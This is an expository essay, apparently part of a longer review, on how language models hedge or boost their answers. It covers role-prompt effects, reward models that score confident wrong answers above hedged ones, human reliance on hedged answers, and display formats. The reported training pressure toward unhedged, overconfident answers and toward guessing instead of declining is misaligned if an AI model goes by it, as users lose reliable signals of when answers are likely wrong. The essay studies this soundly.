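If a hedge reports how sure a model is of a fact, the hedge shouldn't depend on who asks. Ulmer and colleagues tested this by giving their six models the same 250 trivia questions in nine settings. In the neutral setting, the model only had to answer accurately. In the other eight, it played a role, such as an employee who wants to impress the boss, a citizen at an audience with a monarch, a suspect under interrogation, or a parent talking to a child. The instructions told it to choose between expressing its confidence in words, giving a percentage, and doing neither.

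In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty with either words or a percentage, or not at all. In front of the monarch, they almost always expressed it, and often used both despite the instruction to pick one. The facts were no harder than before, so the difference must come from the role.

The roles also changed how well the expressions matched the answers. For percentages, the researchers sorted answers into bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers. In their tests, this error went as high as 44%, which is what a model would score if it always claimed to be 95% sure and was right 51% of the time. For words, they used a measure called Yule's Y. In its standard form, it is:

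Y = (√(HW × BR) − √(HR × BW)) ÷ (√(HW × BR) + √(HR × BW))

HW and HR are the numbers of wrong and right answers with a hedge, and BW and BR are the numbers of wrong and right answers with a booster. Suppose a model hedges 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and adds boosters to 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Y is then (60 − 10) ÷ (60 + 10), or about 0.71. The models' scores ranged from 1, a perfect score, to below zero, which means a model tended to hedge right answers and add boosters to wrong ones.

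A single empty category can produce the extreme scores, so they should be read with some caution. A model that hedged 100 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and used a booster only three times, each time in a right answer, would also score 1.

The experiment counts against the view that every hedge reports doubt about the answer. The result is easy to describe at the level of context, where changing the prompt changes the probability of a hedge. Doubt could still play a part, since people also hedge more when speaking to their superiors, and some of their hedges still come from doubt. Some of the role descriptions also asked for a particular manner, such as a scientist's precision, so the models may just have been following instructions.

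Models also use hedges, boosters and other epistemic markers much more often when the prompt asks for them. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found at least one such marker in only 5% of answers to a plain prompt, but in 65% of answers to a prompt that requested them.

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026) compares three ways of putting the same 100 questions to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One version invited caveats and nuances, one was the bare question, and one ended with "No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini scored how much each of the 900 answers hedged, from 0 (not at all) to 4:

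| Type of question | Caveats invited | Bare question | "No maybes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as who wrote *Hamlet* | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

This is a high-school student's first paper, and it has obvious limits. The prompts differ in what they request as well as in how firmly they are worded, and a human rater gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o mini only 67% of the time. But the drop is large in all three models, and an instruction to leave out "maybe" can hardly have changed what they had learned about remote work. One answer shows how hedging can change without a change in uncertainty. Asked whether it is ethical to eat meat and told not to qualify its answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it isn't, then added that it had left out the qualifiers only because the user had asked it to, and that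 this was misleading.

### What preference training rewards

Training changes a model's hedging in all conversations, not just one as a prompt does. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same models to find out which stage of training affects hedging most. The versions with only pretraining produced more hedges than boosters, as did a GPT-3 model that also had instruction tuning. After training on human preferences, the models produced more boosters than hedges.

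The researchers then examined a public reward model, a second network that scores answers during this kind of training. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies worded in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with boosters 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would learn to avoid hedges, regardless of how likely its answers were to be correct.

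Zhou and colleagues also looked at the human choices behind the reward model's scores. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. When people compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. They also slightly preferred plain text to text with boosters.

That is a mild bias, and the reward model seems to have magnified it. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one text to the other:

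P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

By this formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means people would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time. The people in the data compared longer texts of many kinds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is very large.

Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one from the 2024 study and the leader of a public ranking. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" and argued that a good reward model should rank the four possible replies like this:

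right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

All five reward models got the end of this order wrong, scoring a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Commercial chat systems may use other reward models, which outsiders can't test in this way.

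Training does not simply remove hedges. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* reports that instruction-tuned models produced many more epistemic markers than untuned models did on the same questions. This is compatible with the 2024 results, which compared hedges with boosters rather than counting all markers. Ulmer and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tian and others, who found that after preference training, the percentages models state became better calibrated while their token probabilities became worse calibrated.

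These findings make it hard to infer anything from the absence of a hedge. A model may answer without hedging because it has strong evidence for the answer, or because its training penalised every other kind of response.

### Can statistics replace the state of mind?

The statistical account has worked well so far, but it doesn't rule out an internal state that helps produce hedges. Something in the network makes "Perhaps" more probable after some questions than after others. It might represent how famous the people in the question are, the role in the prompt, or how good the answer is.

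Two models could have the same figures at all three levels but hedge for different reasons. One hedges when an internal signal marks its answer as weak, and the other hedges when the question contains rare names. As long as weak answers and rare names occur together, we can't distinguish the models by their output. If developers then train both on the complete history of a little-known town, the first will stop hedging about the town because its answers are now good, while the second will continue because the names are still rare. To predict which model will stop, we need to know what happens inside them, because their earlier figures were the same.

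Some of the statistical studies suggest that a model's hedges reflect more than a copied habit of hedging to suit the topic and tone of a prompt. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 about 50 examples in which answers it had assigned low probability came with a hedge, then tested it on 100 new questions. It was right in 74% of the answers it hedged and 83% of those it didn't. The entropy of its token probabilities was also higher when it hedged (0.70 compared with 0.52). When the researchers taught it to use boosters instead, it was right about 80% of the time with or without one. However, the hedges were only a little better placed than random ones would have been, and the link with entropy is a correlation.

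Fein and colleagues found something similar when they tried to remove the penalty for hedging from their reward models. They found a direction for hedging, p, by the same subtraction of averages that Kumaran and colleagues used for confidence, and scaled it to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations, h, behind every score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

After the change, each reward model scored plain answers above hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers above plain ones on questions where it had not. The models evidently contained some information about whether their rankings were right, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden. Someone who saw only the original scores would have concluded that these models simply score hedged answers lower.

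A second objection is that we can also describe people's hedges by their frequency and context. Suppose a doctor says "probably" before 30% of her diagnoses, picked up the habit from her teachers, and is right in 80% of those cases. She may still have been unsure about the patient she saw this morning. Similarly, a statistical description of a model's hedges is no evidence that the model has no doubts. Critics who say that a hedge is "just statistics" must also claim that nothing else helps to produce it, and the experiments that changed models' ratings and wording by altering their activations are evidence against that claim.

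Defenders of the statistical approach can accept both objections, because they don't have to deny that internal states exist. They argue that we should assume no more than we need. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a chatbot's "probably" needs its accuracy on similar questions, and that figure doesn't depend on what philosophers decide about belief. This argument is convincing for practical purposes but less so as a general rule, because an account with fewer assumptions is better only if it explains as much. For Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, a single number for degree of belief predicted 16 different responses, and listing 16 separate frequencies is not obviously simpler.

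They also argue that statistics allow fair comparisons between very different systems. Nobody knows how to compare a doctor's doubt with a chatbot's, and a weather display has no doubt to compare. But anyone can check how often each was right after "probably". If the doctor was right 80% of the time and the chatbot 60%, the difference is useful to patients, provided that both faced the same cases. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, GPT-5's answers with a given hedge tended to be more consistent on tasks where the model was more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.63, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the correlation was only 0.07. A comparison of the two models' hedges could therefore come out differently depending on the tasks.

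### Mental words with technical meanings

Words such as "confidence" and "calibration" can bring the disputed idea that hedges express uncertainty back into a purely statistical study. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. It is straightforward to measure when the model prints "85%", but when it prints "perhaps", researchers first have to decide how much confidence the word states, usually by asking how people understand it. The resulting score then compares the model's accuracy with the confidence a human speaker would have meant by the word.

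Other terms imply more about the model. Ulmer and colleagues start from a definition by Baan and others, on which uncertainty is a lack or limit of an agent's knowledge. Using this definition treats the model as an agent that knows things before any hedges have been counted. The subtitle of the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues refers to models' "reluctance to express uncertainty", which implies that models have doubts and hold them back. The study found that only 5% of answers to a plain prompt contained a marker. Fein and colleagues write of a reward model's "true uncertainty", but they checked whether it had ranked the right answer first.

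A compromise is to keep the familiar words but give them technical meanings, as physicists did with "work" and "force". A physicist can say that a man who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work on it, and other physicists understand that she isn't describing his effort. Liu and Cohan do this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, where they define a model's "internal confidence" in a sentence as its sampling consistency.

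Readers can test whether authors keep to a stipulated meaning by replacing the word with its definition, much as Milička asks authors to be able to translate their shorthand. Liu and Cohan's main result still holds after this substitution. "Models struggle to differentiate markers by internal confidence" becomes "the agreement among a model's repeated answers is much the same whichever hedge it uses", which is what they measured. The substitution does not work for their suggestion that models may have an "implicit understanding of internal confidence levels", because consistency is not evidence of what a model understands.

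They also call consistency an estimate of the model's confidence. If confidence simply is agreement among repeated answers, the word "estimate" is harmless, because 20 answers can only estimate the agreement that 2,000 would show. But if consistency estimates a state the model has before anyone repeats the question, the definition only provides a way to measure that disputed state, and authors who mean this still need evidence that it exists.

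Similar technical terms can also have different definitions. "Marker internal confidence" refers to consistency and "marker confidence" to accuracy, but a reader who sees only the abstracts could take both to mean the model's degree of belief. "Consistency with 'probably'" and "accuracy with 'probably'" are about as short and harder to confuse.

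## What readers infer from a hedge, and how systems could word it

The critics' fifth premise is that accepting the label "verbalised uncertainty" misleads researchers and users. This premise is about people misled by someone else's description of a model, whereas most of the experiments study what people infer from the model's own wording. Suppose a student asks a chatbot when New Mexico became a state, and it replies, "I'm not sure, but it was 1912". She concludes from this wording that the chatbot knows its own limits, though she may never have heard the label. Her father, who doesn't use chatbots, reads in a newspaper that the program "was unsure" and imagines something that hesitates. The fifth premise covers his case but not hers.

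### A warning that can also suggest self-knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts expressions that could make a system seem human into 19 types, such as claims to emotions, relationships or a body. It is based on 395 pieces of output that someone had described as human-like or harmful. Hedges fall under self-assessment, meaning text that suggests a system can evaluate its own knowledge, abilities and actions. The examples include "maybe", "not quite sure" and "try", which implies that the attempt may fail.

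DeVrio and colleagues point out that a hedge may remind users that an answer could be wrong, so that they rely on it less, but may also lead them to see the system as a good judge of its own limits. The second effect could undo the first, because a student who thinks the chatbot marks its doubtful answers has a reason to stop checking the unmarked ones.

"I'm not sure" suggests more about the system than "perhaps" does under this taxonomy, because its first-person pronoun puts it under a second type, self-awareness and identity, while "perhaps" counts under only one.

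The taxonomy lists expressions that might make a system seem human, but does not measure how strongly any of them affects readers. The researchers deliberately interpreted "human-like" broadly when they annotated the output. They also chose output that people had already singled out, so their collection can't show whether "maybe" is rarer in output that nobody finds human-like.

The student's impression is also sometimes right. If a chatbot's hedged answers are wrong much more often than its other answers, it does mark some of its errors, whatever happens inside it. The dilemma is worst for a chatbot whose hedges are unreliable, as many models' are, because users would credit it with a skill it lacks.

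### How far people rely on hedged answers

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect people who use a language model to answer medical questions. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in that experiment were less likely to rely on answers hedged with a personal pronoun than on answers hedged without one. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that first-person hedges also lowered people's confidence in the system. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adds that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance when the model was wrong, and that an impersonal version worked less well.

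This finding complicates the case against chatbots using "I", because the first-person wording was the better warning, even though it also suggests the most about the system. But the experiment is from 2024, and people who have since used chatbots every day may react differently to the same phrases.

Zhou and Hwang used a trivia game to measure whether people relied on an AI agent's answers. A player saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and only the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". The player then chose to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored nothing. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

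In one experiment, players met two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. One agent used boosters and moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". The other used weak hedges such as "It could be..." and the same moderate phrases. Players relied on about 95% of the answers with boosters and fewer than 10% of those with weak hedges. They relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the less confident agent used them. The gap was widest, at 20%, for "I'm pretty sure it's...".

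One agent used "I'm pretty sure" as its strongest phrase and the other used it as its weakest, so players had good reason to read it differently. Zhou and colleagues note that people adapt to human speakers in the same way. But people can make this adjustment without believing that the agent has doubts, just as they can learn to correct for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too low.

The reliance rates also don't measure how likely people thought the answers were to be right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, a player should look up any answer with less than an even chance of being right, so someone who takes "It could be" to mean a 40% chance would never rely on it.

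In another experiment, one agent opened half its replies with a friendly greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" Players rated this agent about a third warmer than an otherwise identical one, but their reliance on it was less than 2% higher. Reliance differed by 30% between players who saw the agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent, but this is a correlation, and players who already trusted the agent may have rated it higher on everything. One greeting, a stiff offer of assistance, made the agent seem less human-like but still slightly raised reliance, so seeming human can't be the whole explanation either.

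Players also relied on weak hedges more often in college mathematics (15% of the time) than in law (7%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may still think of computers as good at calculation. If so, the mistake comes from treating a language model too much like a calculator rather than too much like a person.

### Shaded words, diagrams and scores

A system can also show uncertainty without writing a hedge. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. They were divided equally among four versions of the display:

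- no sign of uncertainty
- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- the text of the answer with less certain words shaded in darker red

The scores for whole answers and arguments were elicited ratings, while the shading came from token probabilities:

word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

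If a drug's name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.29. A high value may only reflect a choice between two synonyms.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
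| Arguments | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

Shading was meant to mark weak points in the answer, but it made people agree with the model more often. Perhaps the unshaded words looked reliable by comparison, which would be a visual form of the dilemma that DeVrio and colleagues describe. The diagram made people check less without making them agree more. Villavicencio and colleagues think it may have helped people judge the answer without outside sources. Participants' accuracy didn't improve, but it didn't fall significantly, so the checking they skipped may not have helped much on questions this hard.

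People who saw the diagram or the single score were also less confident in their own answers. Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 without a display, 4.09 with the single score and 3.96 with the diagram. Participants got about a third of the questions wrong, so some loss of confidence was reasonable.

The displays differed in both the source of their numbers and how much detail they gave, so the experiment can't show that detail alone caused the differences. It does show that removing human-like wording doesn't remove the risk of misplaced trust, since a red background made people agree more without using the word "I".

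### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays of confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source it cited. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

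These readings are a problem for users, but not quite the one that critics of "verbalised uncertainty" have in mind, because a user can believe that 85% of an answer came from its source without believing that the program has doubts. The reading closest to the critics' worry is that the system has checked its own work. The same participant liked the idea of a display because it was good to know that "the system can recognize whether it's fully accurate or not". DeVrio and colleagues warned about this impression of self-knowledge, but eight interviews are too few to show how common it is.

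Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a high or low confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on the best care".

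Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62, and this gap didn't depend significantly on the format. People therefore leaned towards believing an answer even when it was marked with low confidence. Without knowing the truth, they rated right answers only 0.15 points above wrong ones, so they needed a better warning.

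Initial trust was highest for plain labels and lowest for percentages, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference, while correctness changed trust by almost two standard deviations. The trust ratings don't show which format is best, because some of the answers deserved distrust. The participants also only rated a screenshot and didn't have to decide whether to take the drug.

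Trust fell further after a wrong answer marked with high confidence than after a right answer marked with low confidence. The comparison is uneven because a wrong answer should lower trust anyway. But the result fits what Ulmer and colleagues report about human speakers. Those who sound confident persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while those who hedge keep more trust after a mistake. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that displays should err on the side of caution.

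### When someone else calls the model unsure

None of these experiments tests whether a description would mislead the father with the newspaper. It would mislead him only if it made him attribute a state of mind to the program, and if that made him expect something false, such as that the program will always notice its own mistakes. An experiment could show that one of these steps happens without showing that the other does.

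In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) examined how human-like descriptions of technical systems influence trust. They distinguished four kinds of description: those that present a system as thinking, as acting or as communicating, and those that use biological metaphors. "The model was unsure" presents the model as thinking, and "the model told us it was unsure" also presents it as communicating. According to Zhou and colleagues, the effect of human-like description depended on the type of product. This is evidence that such language doesn't always raise trust, and a result for one product can't be assumed to apply to another.

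Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined the other step, how attributing mental states to a model affects trust in it, in *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models*. Ulmer and colleagues cite it among studies of the effects of treating models as human. But a link between attributed mental states and trust wouldn't show that the word "unsure" caused either. A user may credit a chatbot with a mind because it writes fluently, perhaps long before reading any description of it.

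Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to perceive a mind behind text that resembles human conversation, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know a computer wrote the text. If that is right, a newspaper's readers would still get this impression from the chatbot itself, even if the newspaper stopped describing it as "unsure". That description might strengthen the impression, but it would be hard to tell by how much.

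The kind of mind people attribute to a model also matters. Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, such as planning and communicating, from experience, such as feeling pain or pleasure. Someone could take "the model was unsure" to mean that the program had assessed its answer, or that it felt uneasy. The first reading could lead people to trust the model's unhedged answers too much, while the second might lead them to sympathize with it without affecting their trust.

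"Unsure" also differs from most mental words because it gives people a reason to check the answer, whereas a sentence like "the model understands chemistry" gives them a reason to trust the model. So an experiment that found lower trust after the word "unsure" wouldn't show that the word was harmless, because people might distrust that one answer and still have an inflated idea of the system.

Researchers could separate the two effects by giving each person one of two reports about the same chatbot: "It was unsure of the date" or "It gave different dates when we repeated the question." They could then ask how likely the date is to be right, whether the chatbot would notice if it made a mistake, and whether it has feelings. If both groups thought the date equally likely to be right, but more people in the first group expected the chatbot to notice its mistakes, that would be good evidence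 for premise 5. Without such a result, the premise is plausible for ordinary readers but unproven, even though researchers increasingly use human-like terms.

### Five wordings compared

Any system that answers the New Mexico question must choose a wording, even if it answers without a hedge. The main options differ in the information they give a user about the date and in what they imply about the system.

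| Option | Example | What it tells the user | What it implies about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it was 1912." | The date needs checking, but not how likely it is to be wrong | It has examined what it knows |
| Impersonal hedge | "It was probably 1912." | The date may be wrong, with a rough idea of how likely that is | Very little |
| Percentage | "It was 1912 (70% confident)." | A precise degree, if the user knows what the number measures | It has a confidence that someone can measure exactly |
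| Visual indicator | "1912" shaded in red | Which part of the answer to check | It monitors its own output |
| No hedge | "It was 1912." | Nothing about the risk of error | It knows the date |

An impersonal hedge can mislead people about the world, even though it seems the safest way to avoid claims about a mind. If a chatbot writes "The date is uncertain" when asked when New Mexico became a state, a user may think that historians disagree. The date is well established, and the program just isn't reliable on such dates. "I'm not sure" at least attributes the problem to the program. "This system often gets dates like this wrong" does the same without using "I", but it is appropriate only if someone has measured how often the system gets them wrong.

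A system that gives a percentage can write "It is 60% certain" or "I am 60% certain". Ulmer and colleagues cite research by Løhre and Teigen, who found that people consider the impersonal form more trustworthy and the personal form more agreeable and engaging. Sounding more trustworthy is not necessarily an advantage in a warning, because people may take "It is 60% certain" for the result of a calculation about history, which a language model hasn't made.

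Ulmer and colleagues also warn that percentages can seem more precise than they are. People usually take a round number such as 60 as an approximation and a number such as 62 as the result of a calculation. Using a vague word can be more honest when nobody knows the exact probability. But most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels, and some especially wanted percentages for medical questions.

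Changing the format won't help much if users don't know what the score means. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents and how the system arrived at it. "70% confident" could become "In tests, 70% of answers with this score were right" or "7 of 10 attempts gave this date". Users can judge how far to trust the answer only from the first wording.

Visual indicators can mark a single claim, which is useful in a long answer where only one date is doubtful. Their meaning still depends on a caption. "High confidence" repeats the disputed word "confidence", and "Researched" would suggest that the program had checked something. In one of the low-confidence versions that Warren and colleagues tested, the chatbot wrote that not all "the sources I checked" agreed. This describes the state of the evidence, but it also claims that the chatbot checked sources, which would be false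 for a system that hadn't searched anything.

### Whether systems should imitate human hedging

Ulmer and colleagues think models should communicate uncertainty more as people do. They call this "anthropomimetic uncertainty", from the Greek for "human" and "imitating". They say they are not arguing for measures that make people see models as more human. They think people will see anything that holds a conversation as human to some extent, and that human-like hedging can reduce the resulting risks.

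One paper recommends that a model use the same expression for claims that are about equally likely, as individual people tend to do. The model should also explain why it is uncertain and adapt to the user, since two people may act differently on the same warning. Of the methods in the 53 papers surveyed, only 19% worked hedges naturally into an answer, while 61% used numbers.

Ulmer and colleagues' argument depends on separating how a system is designed from how people interpret it, a distinction that Freire and colleagues also make. A system can imitate one human habit without anyone having to believe it has a human mind. But design affects interpretation, and a chatbot that hedges like a thoughtful colleague may lead users to expect a colleague's judgement elsewhere. Ulmer and colleagues don't test whether their proposal would have this effect.

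Parts of the proposal have little to do with being human. A barometer should also be consistent, giving the same reading for the same pressure. The best explanation of a hedge is often about evidence, such as "Two of the pages I found give different opening hours". A system could shorten this to "Two pages give different opening hours", without referring to itself. The user can check this and decide which page to believe, which makes it more useful than "I feel less confident about museums", though the latter would sound more human.

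The recommendations can also conflict. Suppose a system adapts its wording so that a reckless investor reads "This might work" and a nervous one reads "This will probably work", although the chance is 70% for both. Each may make a better decision, but "might" no longer has a stable meaning, and the two investors can't usefully compare what they were told. It would be better to give both the same estimate in the same words, and adapt the advice about what to do.

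Rules requiring less human-like wording already exist. DeVrio and colleagues describe a set by Glaese and others that forbids a dialogue system from claiming to be human or to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions. "Perhaps it was 1912" clearly follows these rules, but "I think it was 1912" might count as an opinion. Developers could reword most useful warnings to comply.

Human-likeness can't be removed completely from a system's wording because, as DeVrio and colleagues emphasise, all language is fundamentally human. Even a bare "1912" answers a question as a person would. DeVrio and colleagues also warn that defining what counts as human-like can imply that people who don't communicate that way are less human.

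The disagreement is therefore mostly about first-person hedges. Kim and colleagues' finding that people relied less on answers containing these hedges supports keeping them. The argument for dropping them is that they seem to imply self-knowledge, though the effect of this implication on users' decisions is less well tested. A developer could reasonably keep "I'm not sure" for answers that are wrong more often, and replace it with an explanation of the evidence where one is available. Using the phrase for politeness is hard to defend, because it would imply self-knowledge without warning users that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

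### The cost of no warning

Users don't treat an answer without hedges as neutral. Zhou and colleagues left such answers out of their trivia game because earlier work had shown that people almost always rely on them. Removing a chatbot's hedges to avoid anthropomorphism may therefore make it seem more knowledgeable.

Declining to answer avoids this problem, but people can find it less satisfying than a false answer. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people evaluate a series of 18 replies, which included right answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants were most satisfied with right answers. They rated false answers as less accurate but still preferred them to refusals. A model trained on such satisfaction ratings will learn to guess rather than decline.

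A short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, made refusals more acceptable, but only when refusals were rare. People with a strong need for definite answers judged systems that refused more harshly and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment also bears on the dilemma about hedges. Participants didn't rate the definite answers of systems that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of a system that always answered, as they might have if admitting limits made a system look like a good judge of them. This counts against the worry that any sign of caution inflates trust. It isn't decisive for hedges, because a refusal contains no answer, and "I'm unable" may sound like a lack of ability rather than careful judgement.

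Critics could also do harm by persuading people that hedges mean nothing. In the earlier invented example, 100 of the model's 250 hedged answers were wrong, and so were 100 of the other 750. A user who has time to check 250 answers can choose among them in two ways:

| Which 250 answers she checks | Errors she finds | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|
| The hedged ones | 100 | 100 |
| A random selection | 50 | 150 |

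A reader who believes that "perhaps" is only a word the model copied may check answers at random and find half as many errors as she would by checking the hedged ones. If she believes instead that the model always knows when it is unsure, she may check only the hedged answers and assume that the rest are right. She would do better to know the error rates of both the hedged and the unhedged answers.

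Developers can make the same mistake. If they assume that a network has no internal signal of error, they won't look for one and may train away hedges that depended on it. They may also leave in hundreds of hedges unrelated to such a signal because they assume that every hedge reflects one. To find out which hedges are worth keeping, developers have to check them against the model's errors and, where they can, its activations.
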